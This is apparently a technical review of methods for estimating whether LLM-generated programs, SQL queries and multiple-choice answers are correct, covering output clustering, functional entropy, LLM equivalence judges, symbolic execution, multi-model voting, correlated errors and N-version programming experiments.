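The quality of test inputs affects these scores more than their number. Valentin and colleagues generated inputs by fuzzing, or making many small random changes to a few starting examples, such as adding an element to a list or swapping two. They used the benchmark's own test inputs as starting examples, because examples from a language model might make that same model's programs look better. This avoids a weakness of functional clustering, in which GPT-4o tested its own programs, but it depends on test inputs that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

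He and colleagues also tested their method without access to the benchmark's tests, producing inputs from the function's parameter types and hints in the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC of their second score fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench, and from 0.804 to 0.723 on C++ tasks from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval. The lower figures better indicate how the score would perform in ordinary use.

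Adding more inputs of the same kind helped little. On 50 LiveCodeBench tasks, He and colleagues found no measurable gain from using 1,000 inputs instead of 10. For GPT-4o on MBPP, Valentin and colleagues flagged 68% of faulty tasks with 100 inputs and 74% with 10,000. Some faults evidently don't show up no matter how many times a fuzzer changes the same starting examples, and errors repeated across the programs can't show up at all. For GPT-4o-mini, just three programs and three inputs gave an AUROC of 0.783, about 93% of the value for ten of each, and took roughly two seconds per task instead of six.

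### Tasks with several valid outputs

Exact comparison of outputs fails when a task has more than one correct answer. Suppose a task asks for any shortest route through a maze, and correct programs return three different routes with probability 0.15 each. A wrong behaviour with probability 0.23 would then form the largest cluster, although correct programs are nearly twice as common. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes this failure and gives a harder real case. On one LiveCodeBench problem, GPT-4o produced a correct solution with an estimated probability of 0.07, against 0.23 for the most common wrong behaviour. Even if all the correct programs had been merged into one cluster, it would have been smaller than the cluster for that wrong behaviour.

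*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls strict clustering brittle and instead compares programs input by input. It returns the medoid, the program that disagrees least with all the others, which is close to what MBR-Exec did in 2022. If ten programs agree on 19 of 20 inputs but each handles the last one differently, strict clustering puts each program in its own cluster, while the medoid rule still counts their agreement on the other 19. With 32 programs per task from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached over 40% accuracy. But ignoring small differences can make a confidence score less reliable, because the one input on which programs differ may be the one that reveals a fault.

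Another approach is to check properties of the output. In the maze, a program could verify that a route starts and ends in the right places and never crosses a wall. For BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve several files, side effects and random operations, He and colleagues grouped programs by which conditions from the task description their outputs satisfied. This gave an AUROC of 0.668, well below the results on simpler benchmarks. The conditions must also be correct. *Semantic Triangulation* describes a LiveCodeBench task for which a generated program and a separately generated condition contained the same misunderstanding.

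### Crashes and timeouts

A program that crashes or runs out of time has no output to compare, and recent methods handle such programs differently. *Semantic Voting* (2026) stops each run after five seconds and treats the error type as part of the program's behaviour, so programs that crash in the same way can form a cluster. It prefers clusters in which every run succeeded and returns the shortest program from the largest of them. It also rounds decimal numbers to six places so that rounding differences don't separate equivalent programs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* drops every program that fails on any input. *CoSPlay* (2026) treats a crash as missing evidence and scores clusters by agreements between successful runs.

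Dropping crashed programs and counting them in the total may often select the same program, but the two rules can give very different confidence scores. If six of ten programs crash and the other four agree, the largest cluster's share is 1.0 when crashed programs are dropped and 0.4 when they are counted. The lower score is safer for deciding whether to answer, because six crashes in ten attempts suggest that the task is hard for the model. A threshold tuned under one rule would not be equivalent under the other.

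## Comparisons that change only the equivalence test

In Ding's audit, gpt-4.1's agreement share had an AUROC of at most 0.62 on graduate-level science questions. He et al. reached an AUROC of 0.84 on programs written by GPT-4o-mini by comparing the programs' outputs. The models, the sampling and above all the tasks were different, so these figures don't show that clustering gives a better confidence score than voting. The tasks matter most because wrong programs can differ from one another in more ways than wrong answers to a question with four options.

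A fair comparison of equivalence tests uses the same tasks and samples for each test. For the ten median programs, the largest cluster's share ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the test.

### What each test gets wrong

Researchers have tried six kinds of equivalence test on code:

| Equivalence test | Programs it wrongly splits | Programs it wrongly merges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal text | Equivalent programs written differently | Almost none |
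| Similar code | Equivalent programs that use different algorithms | Programs that differ in one decisive character |
| Equal meaning, according to a language-inference model | Few | Most programs written for the same task |
| Equivalence, according to a language model | Equivalent programs that look unalike | Some programs with subtle differences |
| Symbolic execution | Correct programs that differ only on inputs the task rules out | Programs whose difference the search doesn't find in time |
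| Outputs on test inputs | Correct programs, if the task allows several outputs | Programs that differ only on untested inputs |

Programs rarely match as text, so an early alternative was to measure how similar they look. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented HonestCoder, which withholds programs when the samples are too dissimilar. It draws 20 programs at temperature 1 and compares every pair by their shared runs of tokens, shared pieces of the syntax tree, shared data-flow links between variables, and the closeness of the vectors that a language model computes from the code. The confidence score is a weighted average of these similarities over all pairs, so the method doesn't need to determine whether two programs are the same.

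On Python tasks, HonestCoder had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74 for four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for average token probability. However, Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five programs passed its tests, so the AUROC measures how well the score predicts whether the model can solve a task, not whether a particular program is right. They also tuned the four weights on tasks with known results, which a new user may not have. When He and colleagues later used HonestCoder to predict whether a particular program was right, its AUROC on LiveCodeBench was 0.65 to 0.74.

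### Semantic entropy on prose and on code

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 for answers written in prose. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations, or plausible false statements, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The method uses a language-inference model, a classifier that reads two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each implies the other. If cluster C holds a fraction p(C) of the samples, the entropy is

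−Σ p(C) ln p(C)

The entropy is zero when all samples share one meaning, and it rises as they spread over more clusters. Ten samples that split 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90. If the four samples outside the largest cluster all differ, the entropy rises to 1.23, although the largest share is still 0.6. Unlike the largest share, entropy therefore depends on how the samples outside the largest cluster are split.

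*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on code. Five models were given 1,711 tasks: 1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. For each task, the researchers took one greedy program, whose correctness they wanted to predict, and ten samples at temperature 1. They computed many scores from the same programs, so differences between the scores can't come from the tasks or the sampling.

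With a language-inference model as the equivalence test, more than 80% of the Python and SQL tasks produced a single cluster. These models are trained on pairs of sentences, and they evidently classify two attempts at the same task as paraphrases even if the programs behave differently. When all the programs are in one cluster, the entropy is zero and confidence is at its maximum, whether the programs are right or wrong. The resulting AUROCs were mostly close to 0.5.

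When Bouchard and colleagues skipped the clustering and averaged the classifier's estimated probabilities that two programs don't contradict each other, the AUROC was still about 0.70 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. Much of the loss in performance therefore came from turning those probabilities into yes-or-no judgments.

### A language model as the equivalence test

Bouchard and colleagues replaced the classifier with a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it whether two programs would give the same outputs on all valid inputs. Each new program joins the first cluster whose representative the model judges equivalent to it, or starts a new cluster if there is none. Bouchard and colleagues call the entropy of these clusters "functional entropy", although the method never runs a program. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models, except in the language-inference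 row, which gives ranges.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples the language model calls equivalent to the greedy program | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Number of clusters, same equivalence test | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Clusters from the language-inference model | 0.50–0.53, but 0.74 for one model | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| CodeBLEU (similarity of text, syntax and data flow) | 0.78 | 0.67 | not available |
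| Similarity of code vectors | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average token probability, one sample | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Least probable token, one sample | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Least certain token choice, one sample | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The average token probability here is a geometric mean. The method in the last row finds the point in the program where the model spread its probability most evenly over the most likely next tokens. It did better than the average token probability, probably because most tokens in a program are routine, and averaging over them obscures the few that determine whether the program works.

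The first three rows use different formulas to turn the same judgements into a number, and their averages differ by at most about 0.03. Replacing the language-inference model while keeping the entropy formula usually raised the Python AUROC by more than 0.3. The equivalence test therefore matters much more than the formula. A functional equivalence score ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

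On Java, however, CodeBLEU did just as well, and no score did very well. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's boilerplate makes samples less diverse. The tasks may be another cause. The Java problems are translations of basic exercises, yet all five models solved only 48% to 57% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53%, compared with 91% of the Python contest problems. Ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests could explain why strong and weak models fail about equally often on easy tasks, and neither would necessarily make the samples disagree.

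Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python results also show why calibration alone is not enough. Average token probability had a calibration error of only 0.015, because the model was nearly always right and the score was nearly always high. But its AUROC was 0.58, so it did little to identify the failures. The share of equivalent samples was better at identifying them, with an AUROC of 0.83, even though its calibration error was 0.200.

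### How often the language model misjudges equivalence

To check for wrong merges, Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs from their most and least accurate models. On 444 Python tasks, all members gave identical outputs in 96% of the clusters with at least two programs. Including cases with crashes lowers the figure to about 94%.

For SQL, 93% to 97% of clusters passed a weaker check, which recorded only whether each query was right. A cluster of queries that were wrong in different ways therefore still passed. GPT-4o-mini got only 21% of the SQL tasks right, so such clusters were probably common.

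Wrong splits were more frequent. Among Python programs with identical outputs, 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 18% of GPT-4o-mini's fell outside the main cluster for that behaviour. For SQL the rates were 45% and 42%, though these are upper limits, because two queries that both pass may still differ on other data. Bouchard and colleagues regard splits as the safer error because they lower confidence, but splits can still make a system withhold correct programs.

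The choice of judge model also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave nearly the same AUROCs as the larger Flash, but with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the AUROC of the share-based score for Gemini 2.5 Pro's SQL queries fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Sampling ten extra Python programs from GPT-4o cost about 3.6 cents per task, and comparing them added 0.2 to 1 cent. Five samples gave most of the benefit of ten.

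Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the programs when good tests and a safe environment are available, and offer functional entropy for when they aren't. They ran many of the Python programs but report no AUROC for clusters based on the outputs, so their experiment can't show how much accuracy a user loses by asking a language model instead of running the programs.

### Outputs compared with a language model's judgement

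He and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They describe every score based on repeated samples by four choices:

- *Equivalence test.* This may be equal text, a language model's judgement, equal outputs or another rule.
- *Aggregation.* Some scores use only the sizes of the clusters, while others compare programs or clusters in pairs.
- *Reference.* A pairwise score may treat all pairs alike or measure everything from one program, such as the one the user will receive.
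- *Dissimilarity.* A difference may count as all or nothing, or in proportion to the number of inputs on which it appears.

The largest-cluster share uses outputs and cluster sizes, so the last two choices don't apply. The score that He and colleagues prefer uses outputs, compares clusters with the first program and counts differences by degree. Their main experiment compares it with complete methods that differ from it in several choices at once, so it is hard to tell which choice helped.

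A minor table on time limits contains a cleaner comparison. It includes a score labelled only "SE", whose values change with the time allowed for running each program. A language model that merely reads the code would be unaffected by that limit, so SE is probably the entropy of clusters based on outputs. On GPT-4o-mini's LiveCodeBench programs at the usual limit, the figures are:

| Score | AUROC |
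|---|---|
| Entropy, clusters judged by a language model | 0.607 |
| Entropy, clusters based on outputs (probable meaning of "SE") | 0.824 |
| Outputs, with differences counted by degree | 0.826 |
| The same, measured from the first program | 0.844 |

If this reading is right, changing the equivalence test added 0.22, counting differences by degree added 0.002, and measuring from the first program added 0.018. At the other two time limits, counting by degree added 0.002 and 0.010. Most of the gain would then come from using outputs rather than from measuring distance.

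An example from He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In each of two tasks, ten programs split into groups of eight and two. The group of eight was right in the first task, but all ten programs were wrong in the second. He and colleagues explain this difference by the distance between the groups, which disagreed on only a tenth of the inputs in the first task and on every input in the second. But the first program was in the group of eight in the first task and in the group of two in the second. The share of programs in its group therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.2, which separates the two tasks without using distances. The share in the largest cluster is 0.8 in both tasks, so it can't be used to detect the failure.

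The low figure for the language model's judgement conflicts with Bouchard and colleagues' results. Both groups tested GPT-4o-mini on the 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks, but functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.859 in Bouchard and colleagues' test and 0.607 in He and colleagues' version. The temperatures were 1 and 0.6 respectively, but this probably explains little of the gap, since He and colleagues' best score rose only from 0.78 to 0.85 between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The judging model or its instructions are more likely causes. With a good judge, reading the code may work about as well as running it, at least for ranking programs on this benchmark. In He and colleagues' tests, running the code took about 6 seconds per task, compared with 13 for reading it.

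### What symbolic clustering does

Test inputs and language models can both miss a difference between two programs. Symbolic execution instead treats the inputs as unknowns, follows each path through a program and records which conditions lead to that path. A solver can then look for an input on which the two programs differ. No method can decide equivalence for all programs, so the search needs a limit.

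Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, sampled five programs for each LiveCodeBench task and grouped them this way. Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that the method compares the exact sequence of states a program visits. An extra pass through a loop, or a loop in place of recursion, would separate programs with identical outputs and make the score too low.

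The objection has some basis in Sharma and David's definition, which requires matching traces to be identical and includes every variable on the path in a trace. But the same passage explains this to mean that no input makes the two programs diverge. The experiments used a tool called CrossHair to search for such an input for up to ten seconds per pair, and put the programs in the same cluster if it found none. Two programs that reach the same outputs by different loops would therefore stay together. The more likely error is the opposite of the one Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe, because programs whose difference is hard to find also stay together.

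The clustering rule can spread such an error. If program A matches B and B matches C, then A and C share a cluster, even if the tool has found an input that separates them. One search that runs out of time can therefore merge two clusters whose programs behave differently. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also describe semantic entropy as grouping answers by the similarity of their vectors, whereas Sharma and David, and Bouchard and colleagues, describe it as grouping them with a language-inference model.

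Sharma and David measured the correlation between uncertainty and the fraction of tests that the top-ranked program passed. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation. These are the results on easy tasks:

| Method | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | codegen-6B-mono |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy with a language-inference model | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Symbolic clusters, weighted by token probabilities | −0.56 | −0.24 |
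| Symbolic clusters, every program weighted equally | −0.51 | −0.31 |

The program's own probability correlated only weakly with correctness, at 0.17 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. The language-inference model failed here too, as it did in a separate experiment by Bouchard and colleagues. Token probabilities also added little once programs were clustered, so the method can work with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

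Unlike ordinary entropy, the published formula adds −log p(C) over the clusters without first multiplying by p(C). With five equally weighted programs and base-10 logarithms, a 4–1 split gets an uncertainty of 0.80 and a 3–2 split gets 0.62, so the stronger majority counts as less certain. Ordinary entropy gives 0.22 and 0.29, in the expected order. In one of the paper's own examples, three wrong programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The published formula gives an uncertainty of 7.4, and ordinary entropy gives about 0.002. Symbolic clustering succeeds on that example only because the formula gives so much weight to rare programs.

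The claim that abstention reduced false positives to 0.01% also needs correcting, because a single false positive among the benchmark's 831 tasks would be 0.12%. The published percentages for correct decisions, false positives and false negatives should add up to 100, which requires false positive rates of about 1.3% for one version and 1.9% for the other. Fractions of 0.01 and 0.02 were probably printed as percentages. Many incorrect programs were also removed to balance the data, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

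### Voting on the results of database queries

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a database query. A system can run several queries on the database and vote on the tables they return. This voting is also behaviour-based clustering, with the database as the only test input.

Suppose the question is how many customers placed an order in March. Four of ten queries correctly count customers, and six count orders. If five customers each placed one order, every query returns 5 and the agreement share is 1.0. On a copy of the database in which one customer ordered twice, the queries split 6 to 4, and the majority is wrong. The accidental agreement is harmless if the user only wants today's number, since 5 is correct, but not if somebody saves the winning query for a monthly report.

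Different wrong queries can also return the same wrong result. For example, a misspelt name, an impossible date and a faulty link between tables can all produce an empty table. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a vote over 16 queries at temperature 1.2 that discards failed queries and empty results before grouping the rest. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) also excludes empty results. But an empty table is sometimes the right answer, such as when a user asks for overdue invoices and there are none. Excluding empty results can also inflate the agreement share, as dropping crashed programs does.

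Comparing whole tables can also count queries as different when they return essentially the same data. *SIRIUS-SQL* gives column order and column names as causes of these false differences, and proposes counting agreement cell by cell, so that a query gets credit for each value that other queries also return. As a confidence score, this count has the same weakness as the medoid rule for programs.

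*ReToolSQL* argues that voting favours correct answers because wrong queries tend to return different results while right ones converge. This is the scattering assumption again, and the paper gives no count to support it. None of these studies measures how often wrong queries agree by accident.

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) tested how well the vote share predicts correctness when sampled queries are grouped by identical results, by similar vectors, or by the tables, columns and constants they mention. The tests used 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark and 1,533 from BIRD, which is harder. Grouping by results gave the most reliable score of those that need only a model's outputs. However, token probabilities did better when the calculation ignored optional keywords and formatting and treated interchangeable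 expressions as the same.

*DeepEye-SQL* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.954 between vote share and accuracy on BIRD. This figure probably comes from grouping questions by vote share and correlating each group's share with its average accuracy, because a correlation this high across individual questions would mean that vote share separates right and wrong answers almost perfectly. A grouped correlation can be high even when vote share is a weak predictor of whether an individual answer is right. Suppose accuracy rises linearly from 50% at the lowest share to 80% at full agreement, with questions spread evenly in between. The grouped correlation is then 1, but one in five unanimous answers is wrong and the AUROC is only 0.61.

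*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) cites a study by Richardson on BIRD and Spider, in which scores based only on a model's outputs, including agreement between query results, had AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.68. A language model that judged the answer reached 0.72 to 0.78, and a group of judges from two providers reached about 0.82. In *DeepEye-SQL*, re-examining queries with low agreement raised accuracy on BIRD by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points over plain voting, which was right 70% to 73% of the time.

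### The comparison that is still missing

No published test appears to compare plain answer voting with clustering on many inputs using identical samples. He and colleagues list exact-match self-consistency in their taxonomy but leave it out of their experiments. They vary the number of test inputs but never go below three, so they have no result for a single input, where clustering would be equivalent to a vote. Researchers could easily run this experiment with existing programs by grouping them according to their output on one input, then adding more inputs and measuring the AUROC each time. For database queries, the extra inputs would be altered copies of the database.

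## Studies of errors shared between models and between programs

Agreement between two models is better evidence than agreement among one model's answers only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Several studies have measured how often models' mistakes coincide, in both short answers and programs.

### Wrong answers that models have in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of hundreds of models to public multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

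| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. All pairs exceeded chance on Hugging Face, and 97.5% did on Helm.

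In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well a résumé fitted a job description in 1,800 pairings. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairings by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus theirs. The errors of a typical pair of models had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence, because a human rating that is too high or too low shifts every model's error in the same direction, which creates correlation by itself.

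The multiple-choice results could arise even if the models neither copied one another nor learned from the same texts. Suppose one wrong option is much more plausible than the other two, and every model that errs picks the three with probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Two models that err independently will then match 59.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), almost exactly the Helm figure. The cause doesn't matter when counting votes, because the wrong votes go mostly to the same option either way.

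Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most on errors. Having the same developer added 7 percentage points to agreement on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and having the same architecture added 8 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that agreement rises with accuracy, using a different measure that includes the probabilities models give to each option.

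That two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

Part of the link with accuracy probably comes from the questions themselves. Accurate models get the easier questions right, so their remaining errors fall on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found faulty answer keys when it compared the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and for six of the seven the official answer was wrong or more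 than one option was right. Such questions are far too rare to explain an average agreement of 42%, but they show that an error in the key is a serious possibility when nearly every model chooses the same option and the key marks it wrong.

High agreement within each model doesn't filter out these errors either. On the wrong answers that gpt-4.1 shared with the Claude models in Ding's study, the average agreement share was 0.84 to 0.93 for gpt-4.1 and 0.70 to 0.87 for the Claude models.

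Shared errors also distort the results when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

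### A vote of fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects a vote. The legal benchmark tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model answered at temperature zero without internet access.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
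| One model, averaged over the 15 | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 right | 98.4% |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't precisely define this average or give a chance level. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and a question that two models missed would average 67% even if they chose at random. The 87% is therefore not directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

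The vote's accuracy is firmer evidence. If the 15 models erred independently and every question were equally hard, an outright majority would be right about 98% of the time, but the vote was right only 84.3% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true for a user who already knows that Gemini is the best of the 15 models on Colombian law. But the vote was more accurate than 11 of the models and almost ten points more accurate than the average one, so a user who couldn't rank them would have done better to vote than to pick a model at random. Shared errors are not the only reason the vote was less accurate than Gemini, because it also gave the weakest model, which was 57.7% accurate, the same weight as Gemini.

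Some of the shared failures came from problems with the questions. All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues trace two of these failures to answer options such as "both" or "none", one to a document missing from the prompt, one to ambiguous wording and one to a contested legal doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, has an answer option, "thirty percent (10%)", that contradicts itself.

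They also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that models of similar accuracy clustered together, even across companies. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the count of matching choices includes correct answers. Given their accuracies, Opus and Gemini must both be right on at least 77% of the questions, while the minimum for Opus and Sonnet is 67%. The clusters could therefore appear even if the models shared few errors.

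### Why more voters stop helping

A simple model shows why a larger committee can't remove shared errors. Suppose that voter i errs on a case when

√ρ·F + √(1 − ρ)·eᵢ < c

Here F describes the case and is the same for all voters, eᵢ is the voter's own luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ sets how much of the outcome depends on the case. The cut-off c is the value at which Φ(c), the normal probability of falling below c, equals a voter's error rate. With very many voters, the majority is wrong on every case where each voter is more likely to err than not, which happens when F is below c/√ρ. The error rate of the vote therefore approaches

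Φ(c/√ρ)

If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, this limit is 0.4% for a correlation of 0.1, 6% for 0.3 and 14% for 0.6. The Colombian results correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4, although the formula assumes equally accurate voters and only two options. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of this type to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and the fitted model predicted the loss from committee errors on cases not used in the fitting.

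Choosing only good voters doesn't avoid the problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. All ten three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best jury therefore gained only 0.06 percentage points over Phi-4 while using three times as many model calls. Two of that jury's three members, Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, belong to the same family.

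Several related models can also outvote a better one. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family, answered questions about images. The vote was right 86.70% of the time, compared with 86.29% for the best model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, often because related models had made the same mistake. Giving each family one vote would reduce the influence of related models, but it wouldn't help with errors that different families share.

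### Twenty-seven programs for a missile interceptor

The classic experiment on errors shared between programs, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Several proposals for safety-critical software depended on the assumption that they do. One proposal, which closely resembles behaviour-based clustering, was to run two separately written programs on many inputs and assume that the output was right whenever the two agreed.

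Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar points, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and the tests differed between programs because a single set might have removed a common fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a trusted reference program.

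The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Programmers trained at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The second program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs failed independently, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

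About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson describe two of these common mistakes, which overlapped to very different degrees:

- Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but more than one program failed because of it on only eight inputs.
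- More than one programmer overlooked a case in which three points lie on a straight line. In one program this caused 231 failures and in another 37, and the first program failed on all of those 37 inputs.

Programs can therefore share a misconception and still disagree, depending on how the rest of the code uses it. In the first example, comparing outputs would probably have exposed the mistake. In the second, the two programs would have agreed on 37 inputs where both failed, but comparing them would have exposed a failure on most of the rest.

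Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they describe to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

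### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same specification and coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is software that lets a language model write, run and revise code. The researchers used five agent systems with 23 models and had each model write one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output.

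On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected overlaps. Without that program, about 30 coincident failures would be expected under independence, but the observed number would still be 429 or nearly as many.

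The published counts exactly fit a pattern that Ron and colleagues don't describe, in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on another ten. A vote among three programs would then fail on at least one input only if the three included at least two of the 18 or both of the other two. That is true of 5,452 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, which leaves 11,844 without a failure, the number the researchers report.

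The main shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is above 90 degrees, but the circumcircle can be much larger if the triangle is nearly flat. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

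Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the circumcircle mistake less well than it fits a smaller group of failures, because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle has only one correct answer. The smaller group involves two other conditions, which compare angles. The specification allows two formulas for these that are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ within its tolerance for rounding. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one formula and the reference program used the other, so whether the Gemini programs are wrong there is partly a matter of interpretation.

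Changing the programming language or agent system did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with about 63% of pairs in the same language. For agent systems, the figures were 55% for pairs from different systems and 65% for pairs from the same system. However, none of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so using just one of them would have worked as well as any vote.

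### How much the three-program vote gained

A majority vote among three of the agents' programs failed on an average of 131 inputs in a million, compared with 387 for a single program. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for using several programs. Most of the gain comes from outvoting the one very poor program, which accounts for 56% of all single-program failures. Without it, the pattern above gives an average of about 173 failures in a million for a single program and 123 for a vote of three, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

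The gain from voting was limited because 18 of the 48 programs shared the circumcircle mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote fails on those inputs when most of its members are among the 18. For randomly chosen members, the chance of this is 37.5% with one program, 31% with three and 27% with five. A vote among all 48 would have been right on every input, because 27 of them never failed. If 30 programs had shared the mistake instead of 18, larger votes would have failed more often on those inputs than smaller ones, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

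Even a test record without failures can't show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. If a group of three programs chosen in advance passes one million random tests, it probably fails less than three times in a million, but the tests can't establish a much lower rate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability such systems need.

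### What 200 matching outputs leave open

All 48 programs matched the reference oracle on 200 screening inputs, but 21 were faulty. If all the programs were run on the same 200 inputs, as the description suggests, behaviour-based clustering on those inputs would have put every program in one cluster, giving a largest-cluster share of 1.0. A program picked at random from that cluster would have had a 44% chance of containing a fault.

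Screening had removed the programs that failed on those inputs, so their perfect agreement was guaranteed. But 200 new random inputs would probably have given almost the same score. A fault on 419 inputs in a million escapes 200 random tests with probability

(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

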